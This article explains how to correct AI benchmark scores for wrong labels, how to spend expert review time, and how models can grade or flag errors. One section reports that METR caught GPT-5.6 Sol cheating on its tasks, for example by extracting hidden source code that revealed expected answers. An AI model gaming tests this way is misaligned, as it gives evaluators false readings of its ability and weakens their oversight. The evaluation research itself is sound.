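The model in the earlier example, which repeats 90% of the labeller's mistakes, scores 89.6% on 2,000 machine-labelled items. Experts then label 200 separate items, drawn at random from the same supply, and find that the machine's label is wrong on 12% of them. The evaluator scores the model's answer to each of the 200 against both labels and subtracts the machine-label score from the expert-label score. The difference is −1 if the answer matches only the machine's label, +1 if it matches only the experts'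 label, and 0 otherwise. About 22 items have a difference of −1 and two have +1, so the average difference is −9.6 percentage points. The corrected score is 89.6 − 9.6 = 80%, which is the model's true accuracy.

Both samples contribute to the margin of error. The variance of a single item's score in the machine-labelled set is 0.896 × 0.104 = 0.093. The variance of the difference in the audited set is 0.12 − 0.096² = 0.111. The margin is therefore:

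1.96 × √(0.093 / 2,000 + 0.111 / 200) = 4.8 points

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the audit, so labelling another 10,000 items by machine would barely reduce it. If the evaluator had used only the 200 expert labels, the estimate would also have been 80%, with a margin of 5.5 points. Reducing the margin to 4.8 points with expert labels alone would take about 266 of them, so the 2,000 machine labels narrow the margin about as much as 66 more expert labels would.

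*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a tuned version that takes a weighted average of the corrected score and the expert-only score. With the best weights, this average is never less precise than the expert labels alone. In this example, the corrected score gets a weight of about 0.69 and the margin falls to 4.6 points, so the machine labels are worth about 89 expert labels.

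Lee and colleagues prefer an older correction from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of right answers it marks right, and its *specificity*, the share of wrong answers it marks wrong:

corrected score = (measured score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the sensitivity is 98.5% but the specificity is only 46%, because most of the model's wrong answers count as correct under the labels. The corrected score is 0.356 / 0.445, which is again 80%.

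| Method | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 machine labels, uncorrected | 89.6% | ± 1.3 |
| 200 expert labels alone | 80% | ± 5.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | ± 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 80% | ± 4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% | ± 8.3 |

The wrong score has by far the smallest margin of error. The Rogan–Gladen margin is even wider than the one for the expert labels alone, because the evaluator has to estimate the specificity from the 40 or so audited items that the model got wrong, and dividing by 0.445 then more than doubles any error in the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two kinds of correction mathematically and worked out when the prediction-powered kind is more precise.

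Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the audited items are not typical of the test. Prediction-powered inference fails if the model is right more often on the audited items than on the rest, but Rogan–Gladen still works if the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues checked this by holding the true accuracy in the test at 50% and varying it in the audited set from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen was unbiased throughout. It may therefore suit an evaluator who must rely on an old audit of easier material. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and can allow them to differ between groups of responses.

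Intervals that reliably contain the true value can be very wide. Lee and colleagues tested their method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the audit. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, depending on the model. That is too wide to separate two models that are 5 points apart.

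### How many expert labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, however many machine labels it produces. The proof covers every unbiased method that combines a random sample of expert labels with machine labels, as long as each response is either right or wrong and the method does not use the content of the items.

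A case close to the limit shows why. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 items, and the judge flags all five errors but also flags five right answers. Half of the judge's flags are false, and it makes as many mistakes as the model whose errors the evaluator wants to count. By the formula of Dorner and colleagues, even an unlimited supply of this judge's verdicts would make each expert label worth only as much as 1.9 expert labels used without the judge.

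The formula uses *ρ*, the correlation between the scores that the expert and machine labels give:

largest possible gain = 1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

The halving proof doesn't cover the example with 200 audited items, because the labeller is right on 88% of items and the model on only 80%. The formula still applies, though. *ρ*² is 0.34, so the 200 expert labels combined with unlimited machine labels would give an estimate as precise as about 303 expert labels alone.

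Real gains are usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for several judges and models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. It stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain slightly, but not above two for the best models. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they evaluate, and the proof depends only on which of the two is better.

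A judge can save many more labels if it makes far fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A judge can have this advantage when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or when a developer uses a large model to evaluate a small, cheap one. Neither applies when an evaluator wants to know whether the newest model has passed all the others.

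Lee and colleagues compared their correction with using the same number of human labels directly on the test. By their formula, an AI judge that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must be right more than 85% of the time before it can improve on the human labels alone. That threshold applies in the most favourable case, where the model being tested is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than the weaker judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

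### Corrections that rank models wrongly

Comparing two models is harder than scoring one, because a judge may be better at grading one model's responses than the other's. Some evaluators measure the judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another to save expert time. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge both models' responses and compared several estimates of Gemma's lead:

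| Estimate | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates shared | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error and still left Qwen's lead looking statistically certain. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign, but its interval also excluded the true lead. The judge was hardly better than chance at grading Gemma's responses. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09, where 1 is chance and 2 is perfect. For Qwen's responses, the sum was 1.38.

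The judge was more accurate on mathematics questions, and its error rates for the two models did not differ clearly. The true gap between the models was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie. When two models are close, the comparison can therefore be wrong even if a check finds no clear difference in the judge's error rates.

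Fiedler recommends that evaluators state whether a score is raw or corrected, how many human labels there are and which models' responses they cover, and which sources of random variation the interval includes. Evaluators should also publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. If those figures look bad, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than pick the method that gives the most favourable result.

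Separate error rates take no extra expert time when the labels are reference answers that software can check. Software can use the 200 expert answers in the worked example to score every model that attempts those items. Earlier, a model with a true accuracy of 85% scored 76.6% on the same faulty key, 13 points behind the weaker model related to the labeller. The audit would correct the two scores to 85% and 80%. But if the models' errors are otherwise unrelated, the 5-point lead has a margin of error of about 7 points even with the tuned method, so the audit is large enough to show that the 13-point gap was false but not to show that the better model is ahead.

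### When experts disagree for good reasons

All these corrections work only if each item has one right label. Lee and colleagues state that they assume human disagreement is either absent or already resolved. This assumption is reasonable for a math problem such as an integral, but when lawyers judge whether a claim is likely to succeed, an adjudicator can often produce a single label only by discarding some competent opinions.

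An evaluator can publish how the experts' opinions were distributed. Suppose ten lawyers judge 100 claims, agree unanimously on 60 and split seven to three on the other 40. A model matches the lawyers on all 60 unanimous claims and matches the majority on 20 of the other 40. Measured against the majority, it scores 80%, but on each of the 20 claims marked wrong, three of the ten lawyers gave the same answer as the model. A reader who sees only the score might conclude that the model got one claim in five wrong.

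The evaluator could also report how often the model agrees with a lawyer picked at random. This is also 60 + 20 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3 = 80% of claims, but it can be compared with how often two lawyers picked at random agree, which is about 81%. The model is therefore about as close to the lawyers as they are to one another. No model could score above 88% on this measure, because even a model that always sides with the majority matches only seven lawyers in ten on a split claim.

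Separate scores for the two groups of claims, 100% on the clear ones and 50% on the split ones, would be more informative still. If the evaluator also publishes the votes on each item, readers can apply whichever rule suits their purpose. A law firm that wants a conventional opinion may care about the majority view, while one preparing for an unfriendly judge may care more about whether the model can identify the minority's argument.

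However, a split vote can also come from labellers' mistakes. Hansen (2026), in *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, notes that human labels vary partly because people get tired, stop paying attention or change their standards as they learn the task. Researchers often average several people's labels to remove such errors, but Hansen points out that this works only with many labellers whose errors are as likely to fall on one side of the truth as on the other. If seven of the ten lawyers had missed the same recent ruling, the majority would be wrong, and the seven-to-three split would only show how many had read the ruling. Evaluators should therefore ask labellers for their reasons, resolve disagreements about facts, and publish the distribution of labels for the disagreements that remain.

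### One model, three time horizons

Sometimes the disagreement is about the scoring rule rather than any single item. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had evaluated on the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide whether such a run counts as a success, and it published the result under each rule:

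| How METR scored detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated |

The standard rule of counting a run with cheating as a failure makes sense because the model didn't do the task as set. But such a run doesn't show whether the model could have succeeded honestly, which is a reason to discard it. Counting it as a success is hard to defend as a measure of programming skill, though a scorer that didn't check for cheating would do that.

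If METR had published only the first row, readers might have taken 5 to 40 hours as the full uncertainty. That interval contains neither of the other two estimates because it covers only chance variation under one rule, not the choice of rule. The second interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so relabelling a handful of runs can change the result substantially.

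Even these three estimates don't cover all the uncertainty, because each counts a cheating run that METR failed to detect as a success. METR also believes that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and it considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends on labels that other people made.

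### If the audit is biased or the experts are wrong

Every correction based on expert labels assumes that the evaluator chose the audited items properly and that the experts labelled them correctly. Prediction-powered inference requires the audited items to be a random sample. Suppose the evaluator in the worked example audits only the responses that the machine marked wrong. An audit of failures can't find undeserved points. About 11.5% of the audited responses deserve a point, so the formula adds 11.5 points to the machine's score of 89.6% and gives an impossible 101%. Even if the evaluator applies the correction only to the 10.4% of responses marked wrong, the score rises to 90.8%, although the true figure is 80%.

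Careless experts cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the evaluator draws the 200 items at random but shows the experts the machine's labels, and the experts catch only 20% of the errors. The average difference shrinks from −9.6 to −1.9 points, so the corrected score is 87.7%. The margin of error also shrinks, from 4.8 to about 2.5 points, because the experts' labels now rarely differ from the machine's. The result therefore looks more precise even though the audit was worse and the interval excludes the true score.

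Hansen proposes a way to check labels without relying on people being right. A model writes a new text from the label alone, and the researcher measures how similar it is to the original. If a label such as "negative sentiment" is valid, the two texts should be similar. The researcher also tests whether the model can recover a label from a text it wrote itself and whether different labels lead to different texts. Hansen acknowledges that the method would miss labelling and writing errors that exactly offset each other, though she considers this very unlikely. The method suits labels that describe a text, but it would not help with a physics answer key, because a model can write a fluent question to fit a wrong answer.

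When answers are provable, an evaluator can estimate the experts' minimum error rate by giving part of the audit to two of them independently. At least one expert is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 6% of the items, they are wrong on at least 3% on average, and an evaluator who uses one expert's labels should allow for an error of about that size in the corrected score. The true error rate is higher if they also share some mistakes.

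## Where should scarce expert time go, and what can models take over?

Having two experts label the same items shows how often experts err, but it uses hours that could have gone into finding wrong labels. Suppose a machine has labelled 2,000 items, 136 of the labels (6.8%) are wrong, and the evaluator can afford 100 expert hours. At an hour per check, those hours could buy any one of the following:

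| Use of 100 expert hours | Wrong labels found | What the evaluator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Check 100 random items | about 7 | An error rate, to within about 5 points |
| Check 100 suspect items, 60% of them wrong | 60 | Corrected labels, but no error rate |
| Review 100 planted errors | none | The reviewers' catch rate, to within about 10 points |
| Write ten rubrics at ten hours each | none | A standard for grading every later model |

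A *planted error* is a label the evaluator deliberately makes wrong to see whether reviewers notice. An evaluator repairing an old benchmark gains most from checking suspect items, if they are easy to find. An evaluator about to compare a score with a safety threshold has more need to know the label error rate. Correcting seven labels out of 2,000 hardly changes the score, but learning that a fifth of the labels are wrong could change the decision.

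### Finding suspect items

In a school exam, a question that the best pupils miss and the weakest get right probably has something wrong with it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to AI, with language models in place of pupils. For each pair of items, they look at which models passed both, only one or neither. Suppose 80 models attempt items A and B:

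| | Right on B | Wrong on B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on A | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong on A | 20 | 10 |

Only 10 of the 50 models that passed item A also passed item B, compared with 20 of the 30 that failed item A. The two items are negatively correlated, which should not happen if both measure the same ability. Truong and colleagues flag items for expert review using the *tetrachoric correlation*. It assumes that a model answers an item correctly when its hidden score on that item is above some threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden scores for two items are correlated. They average each item's correlations with all the others, and experts review the items with the lowest averages first.

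The justification starts from the habit of reporting a single average score. If that average captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, then the chance of passing an item depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the item's difficulty, *z*:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(*z* − θ))

This probability rises with ability on every item, so no two items should be negatively correlated except by chance. A benchmark that tests several unrelated skills can break this rule even if all its items are sound. A low correlation is therefore a reason to check an item but doesn't prove that it is faulty.

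AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, includes a faulty prompt that tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype. The prompt uses thick slang to request a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" can be slang for a woman, but some models took it literally and wrote stories about birds. Those models scored better than the ones that interpreted the word correctly.

Experts reviewed the 50 items that a new method ranked as most suspect in each of nine benchmarks. At most, 42 of the 50 (84%) in a benchmark were invalid. An earlier team had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid in the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, so 50 questions drawn at random from that set would include about four invalid ones. The new method also led its reviewer to 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the earlier team had missed.

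A question can be invalid even when its answer key is correct, because the grader may reject correct answers. On one GSM8K question, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Grading faults like this made up about 93% of the invalid questions among the first 100 in GSM8K, and a programmer can fix them without a mathematician's help.

The reviewers may also have been quick to find fault. They reviewed items they had reason to suspect, and nothing suggests that anyone mixed in others for comparison. They rejected a question on the factors of 36 − 9*x*² because two options besides the key, 9(2 − *x*)(2 + *x*), also multiply out correctly. Most mathematics teachers would defend the key, since it is the only option factored completely. Doctors reviewed the medical questions, but for subjects like abstract algebra and econometrics the team relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

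The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it needs answers from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and few evaluators can collect answers from that many before they release a benchmark. The method also needs some models to pass an item and others to fail it. If every model fails because the key is wrong, the item has no correlation with anything. The method will probably also miss a wrong key when the strongest models give the same wrong answer, because they pass that item just as they would pass a sound one.

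*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026) describes a way to find suspect multiple-choice questions with only three small models, using the probability that a model assigns to each option. The method replaces the wrong options with the names of cities. A question about cell biology should then be trivial, since only one option relates to cells. If the models still get it wrong, a person reviews the question.

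Of the 4,000 questions from four benchmarks, 30 failed this test. The city names caused 21 of the failures. In 15 of these, the question asked which option did *not* fit a description, so any city was a correct answer. The other nine questions seemed to have real faults.

Song and Park then compared their method with expert labels for 373 questions, nine of which the experts had marked as flawed. Using the city names alone, the method caught two of the nine (22%) with no false alarms. With verdicts from a small language model, GPT-4o mini, added, it flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine (44%). Because there were only nine flawed questions, these rates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 3% to 60% and 14% to 79%.

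The low figures are not surprising, because replacing the other options often removes the evidence that a key is wrong. In one econometrics question that Truong and colleagues found, the answer marked correct is that a "parsimonious" model includes too many variables. Another option gives the right answer, that it includes as few as possible. Replacing every option except the marked one with cities would delete the right answer and leave the wrong one as the only option about models. A language model would probably choose it, so the question would pass.

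### Adding a random sample

The error rate among suspect items can't be applied to the whole set, because those items were chosen for being likely to be wrong. In the example at the start of this section, 60 of the 100 suspect labels were wrong. Since nobody checked the other 1,900 labels, this shows only that at least 3% of all 2,000 are wrong.

The expert can estimate how many of those 1,900 labels are wrong by checking a random sample. If 4 of 100 sampled labels are wrong, that suggests about 76 errors among the 1,900. Adding the 60 already found gives 136, or 6.8% of the set. Since 4 out of 100 is consistent with a rate of about 1% to 10%, the error rate for the whole set could be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

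The combined design finds 64 wrong labels in 200 checks, while 200 purely random checks would find about 14. It also measures the error rate almost as precisely, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points compared with 3.5. An evaluator who uses the audited sample to correct a score needs to keep the flagged items separate from the rest in the calculation, because they make up half of the checks but only a twentieth of the benchmark.

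### Making reviewers commit themselves first

Since reviewers tend to follow suggestions, a project can ask them for their own label before showing them the machine's. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) did this for a set of 648 programming problems with correct and faulty solutions. Two programmers judged each solution. A programmer who thought it worked had to supply four test cases that it passes, and one who thought it didn't had to supply one that it fails. They read two model-written arguments, one defending the solution and one attacking it, only after giving their verdict. When the programmers disagreed with each other or with the original label, a university lecturer in computer science decided. This happened in only 32 cases, so the project needed little of its most qualified reviewer's time.

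A test case is a particularly good kind of reason because anyone can run it. In medicine or law, a reviewer has to write an explanation instead, and even experts who agree that something is wrong may disagree about what it is. When Recchia and colleagues asked a clinician to find the fault in a model's flawed medical answer, the clinician named the same fault as the main annotator in only 34% of 125 cases. A project should therefore use written reasons to help a later expert and to expose reviewers who didn't read the item, but it shouldn't discard a label just because its reason differs from a colleague's.

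After a reviewer has recorded a label, showing them the machine's label can help catch their mistakes. The reviewer can then keep or change their label, giving a reason, and the project saves both versions. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the machine on 40 items and switches to its label on 30. If another expert finds that the machine was right on only 15 of those 30, the reviewer is deferring to the machine, and the project can go back to the original labels.

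Labelling without the machine's help took about 50% longer when Langner and colleagues tried it on short Polish texts. The difference could be far greater for an item that takes hours to solve but minutes to read. An evaluator who can't label every item this way could do so for a random fifth of them and use ordinary assisted review for the rest.

Warning reviewers about the machine's mistakes is easier than hiding its label from them, but less dependable. Recchia and colleagues had pairs of clinicians answer 319 difficult medical questions after showing them a GPT-4 model's long answer to each. Before the last 170 questions, they told the clinicians that the model was right on only about 20% of the set. One clinician, who worked on all the questions, agreed with the model 69% of the time before the warning and 58% after. Nine others, who split the second set of reviews among them, agreed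 54% of the time both before and after. The later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, but the warning did not reliably reduce agreement with the model.

### Sending items to the right person

A reviewer should be able to hand back an item they aren't qualified to judge. For another part of FindTheFlaws, 20 scientists, 17 of them with doctorates in a relevant field, checked solutions to graduate-level science questions, and the organisers reassigned a question if the first scientist lacked the expertise. Each transfer takes a few minutes, but a guess in the answer key would do more harm than that delay.

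Choosing experts by job title sometimes misses the expertise a task needs. Seven of the ten clinicians in the medical study were doctors based in Britain, while the questions came from American medical exams. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question was too hard, the key was wrong, or British and American doctors would treat the patient differently. An American doctor could at least have ruled out the last explanation.

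Truong and colleagues describe a Thai exam question that asks how many nouns a passage contains. The right answer is seven, but the software that scanned the page misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking one for three. In translation, the error looks like an ordinary wrong answer key, but a Thai speaker could see where it came from and how to fix it.

Selecting items for review by suspicion score can leave one specialist with a long queue. If half of the 100 suspect items are in organic chemistry, it would be better to set a quota for each subfield than to delay the audit while a single chemist reviews them all, or to have a physicist review them instead.

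### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Suppose an evaluator hides 50 wrong labels among a reviewer's ordinary work, and the reviewer corrects ten. The catch rate is 10/50 = 20%. The simplest formula for the margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 11 points

either way, or 9% to 31%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from about 11% to 33%. Planting 200 errors and seeing the reviewer catch 40 would narrow it to about 15% to 26%, at four times the cost in review time.

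Even the wide interval helps the evaluator interpret a low change rate. If the same reviewer changed 20 of 1,000 real labels, and all 20 had been wrong, a catch rate of 20% implies that about 100 labels were wrong at the start and 80 still are. At a catch rate of 33%, about 40 wrong labels would remain, and at 11%, about 160. The residual error is therefore probably between 4% and 16%, though the change rate alone might suggest that it is close to zero.

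The planted errors have to look like the model's own mistakes. If they are more obvious, reviewers will catch too many and the labels will seem more accurate than they are, and if they are subtler, the reviewers will seem worse than they are. Recchia and colleagues faced this problem when they built their flawed science solutions. They had GPT-4 write the first drafts and asked expert reviewers to make each error subtle enough to fool someone with some training in the subject. The experts rewrote 165 drafts and accepted the other 33. Planted errors should also be checked to make sure they are errors. In a separate set of mathematics problems, four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right answer despite serious calculation errors.

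Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that inserting flaws is somewhat artificial and that the mix of error types may differ from the mix in other models' work. Evaluators could reduce this problem by reusing real errors. They could take items whose answer keys an earlier audit corrected, restore the old wrong answers, and see which reviewers notice. These errors fooled at least one expert, so they should be reasonably plausible. But somebody eventually found them, and errors that are still hidden may be harder to spot. Reviewers may also recognise a well-known case.

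Catch rates may also differ by kind of error. A reviewer might catch 80% of arithmetic mistakes but only 10% of missing conventions, such as the unstated definition in the CritPt physics question. The evaluator could plant both kinds, creating the second by deleting a sentence from the question, and report a catch rate for each. A single average would depend mostly on how many of each kind the evaluator planted.

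### Models as error finders

A language model can also flag suspect labels directly. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four datasets in which people had labelled whether a short text agrees with its source. The researchers ran four models, each with four prompts, on 160 items from each dataset and averaged the probabilities the models assigned to "consistent" and "inconsistent". When the average favoured a different label from the original, two of the researchers labelled the item independently, without seeing either label, and then discussed any disagreement.

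In one item, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent". The models were 98% confident that this label was wrong, and the two researchers agreed.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
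| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Between a quarter and two-thirds of the models' objections were right, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds were right. An expert could start with these high-confidence objections and stop when the remaining ones are no longer worth checking.

If the two researchers judged correctly, the reported error rates are lower limits for these samples, because nobody checked the items on which the models and the original labels agreed. The researchers' judgement is open to some doubt, since they agreed on only 76% of the items before their discussion. They agreed on 93% after it, but by then their labels were no longer independent.

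Correcting the labels also raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%, but GPT-4 was one of the four models used to select which labels to recheck. Replacing labels only where they differed from the group's answer can raise the group's score but never lower it, as with an audit of failures. Each correction may well be right, but a fair comparison of models would also require rechecking the labels that matched the group's answer.

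A model can help a reviewer without proposing a label. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were shown a model's critiques. This seems safer than suggesting a label, because the reviewer can check the passage that a critique points to.

### Models as graders

Experts also spend many hours grading free-text answers. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, compared five ways for a model to grade such answers with a rubric. It measured the average difference between the model's grade and the experts' grade, as a share of the scoring scale. The method that worked best overall was also the simplest, a single prompt that contains the task, the expert's rubric and the answer, and asks for a grade.

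| What the model graded | Average error, GPT-4.1 with the rubric | Average error, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 34.6% (Prometheus, an older grading model) |
| Attempts to order DNA online | 3.8% | 12.9% (GPT-4.1 nano) |
| School essays | 13.4% | 15.9% (nonexperts) |
| Long biology answers | 12.0% | 18.7% (nonexperts) |

The first two rows show large reductions, of 25 and 9 points, but they compare one model with a weaker one. The last two rows compare GPT-4.1 with people, though only with three nonexperts for each task. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, Dev and colleagues estimate the model's advantage on the essays at 3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. On the biology answers, the same adjustment reduced the advantage to 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. They estimate that the model costs less than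 a thousandth as much as the nonexperts.

These results give good reason to replace nonexpert graders with models, since the nonexperts had to follow an expert's rubric anyway. They don't show that a model can replace the experts, because the model applied the experts' rubrics and was judged against their grades. Having a model rewrite the rubric or split it into smaller criteria often made the grades worse. On the responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% with the original rubric to 43.6% with a rewritten one. The rubric therefore seems a good use of expert time, but a project should still compare some of the model's grades with experts' before relying on the rest, as Dev and colleagues advise.

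Experts can also make good use of their time by writing reference answers, because one careful answer can improve the grading of every response to a question, while grading one response improves only that grade. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. The judges struggled on questions they couldn't answer, and high average agreement with people could hide this. Giving a judge a correct answer written by a person helped a great deal. A small model with good references agreed with human annotators better than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

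### Where models miss errors

Deciding that a solution is wrong is easier than finding out why. In FindTheFlaws, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions to graduate-level science questions from flawed ones, but much worse at naming the first error. A verdict without the right reason may be a lucky guess, and it saves an expert less time because the expert still has to search the whole solution for the mistake.

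Models and people both had trouble finding the mistake when a faulty argument led to the right conclusion. Recchia and colleagues asked programmers to find the mistake in arguments that were right about whether a program worked, but for the wrong reason. A programmer named the same mistake as the reference annotation only 26% of the time, and the models often missed it too. Evaluations of proofs or legal reasoning depend on catching such mistakes, which are harder to see when the final answer is correct.

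Human experts outperformed models most clearly in Lojban, a constructed language with a small community of speakers. The main reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language. Experts' descriptions matched the reference annotations for 87% of the errors, and every model scored far lower. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably better at Lojban. But the result suggests that models help least in fields where few people have written much, which are also the fields where human reviewers are hardest to find.

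Dev and colleagues cite 2025 work in which model judges' scores agreed poorly with those of experts in specialised fields. A model's average agreement with experts across many subjects can therefore make it look safe to use in a subject where it isn't. Evaluators can check this by having an expert in each subfield grade a sample without seeing the model's grades, which is another reason to spread expert hours across subfields.

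### When the model knows more than the reviewer

In some fields, models already review answers better than an expert does. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, yet each agreed with the answer key only 51% to 59% of the time. On the 222 questions where at least one of the two clinicians agreed with the key, most models were better than a single clinician at telling sound answers from flawed ones.

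The models may still have been wrong in some cases where they differed from the clinicians. Recchia and colleagues had chosen the questions so that a GPT-4 model would fail 80% of them according to the key, which selects for questions with wrong keys as well as hard questions. On the 97 questions where neither clinician agreed with the key, the clinicians' answers, the key and the model's answers are all open to doubt. Asking a third clinician to approve one of the answers would add little evidence that it is correct.

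Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion is more useful. In mathematics, a model can write its proof in Lean, which checks the steps automatically, so the reviewer only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question. This still takes skill, but far less than following a long proof in an unfamiliar field. Most questions outside mathematics have no formal statement to check.

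Reviewers can check a program by running tests on it. Failing one fair test proves that a solution is wrong, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it is right, so FindTheFlaws required programmers to give one test to reject a solution and four to accept it. The faulty tests in SWE-bench show that an expert still has to compare the tests with the task description. This means judging what the task requires, which a reviewer can often do without being able to write the solution.

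Experiments can settle some questions about nature. If a model predicts that a modified enzyme will still work at 70 °C, a technician who can't follow the model's reasoning can heat the enzyme and measure whether it works. Laboratory time is expensive, and a failed experiment may only reflect a mistake at the bench, so an evaluator could afford to test a few items at most. Choosing those items at random would at least give an estimate of how often the model's predictions are right.

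When an answer can't be checked by running code or verifying a proof, an expert can judge a debate between two models that disagree. Each model argues its case, and the expert decides between them without having to solve the problem alone. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, but a very persuasive model can still win with the wrong answer.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried to remove the models' incentive to persuade. Two models start with different answers, one of which is correct. They look for the *crux*, the specific premise or step on which they differ, and may change their answers after each exchange rather than defend them to the end. A weaker model then judges which answer is correct. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method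 and 49.2% with standard debate, about the rate expected from guessing.

The improvement may owe little to the judge. If the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which both models agree, then

judge's accuracy ≈ P(both settle on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × *q*

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining dispute. Suppose the models settle on the right answer in 50% of cases, settle on the wrong one in 25% and never agree in the other 25%. A judge who knows nothing has a *q* of 50% and would be right in 62.5% of cases, simply by accepting whatever the models agree on. Jiang and colleagues themselves argue that accuracy depends mainly on the two models when they usually reach agreement. With a person as the judge, that would be close to nominal sign-off, and a mistake that both models share from the start would never reach the judge at all.

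Asking a human expert to settle the crux of a disagreement between models is a more promising use of their time. On the CritPt question about a magnetic model, two language models might give energies that differ by a factor of four. A physicist from a neighbouring field couldn't check either calculation in an hour, but if the models trace the difference to the convention each one used, the physicist can see that the question doesn't specify one. To keep the expert from deferring to the models, the evaluator should ask for a decision on the crux before revealing which answer the models now favour, and should include some cases in which the models agree on an answer known to be wrong.

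An evaluator can test such a method before relying on it. In *sandwiching*, reviewers who know less than the model use the method to label items, and experts who know more than the model label the same items independently. Comparing the labels shows how often the method leads the weaker reviewers to the right one. The test requires experts who know more than the model, so its results may not carry over to harder questions where nobody does. If such a question has no proof, test or experiment to settle it and no deciding point that a person can judge, the evaluator should mark it unresolved and widen the range of possible scores instead of treating the strongest model's answer as correct.
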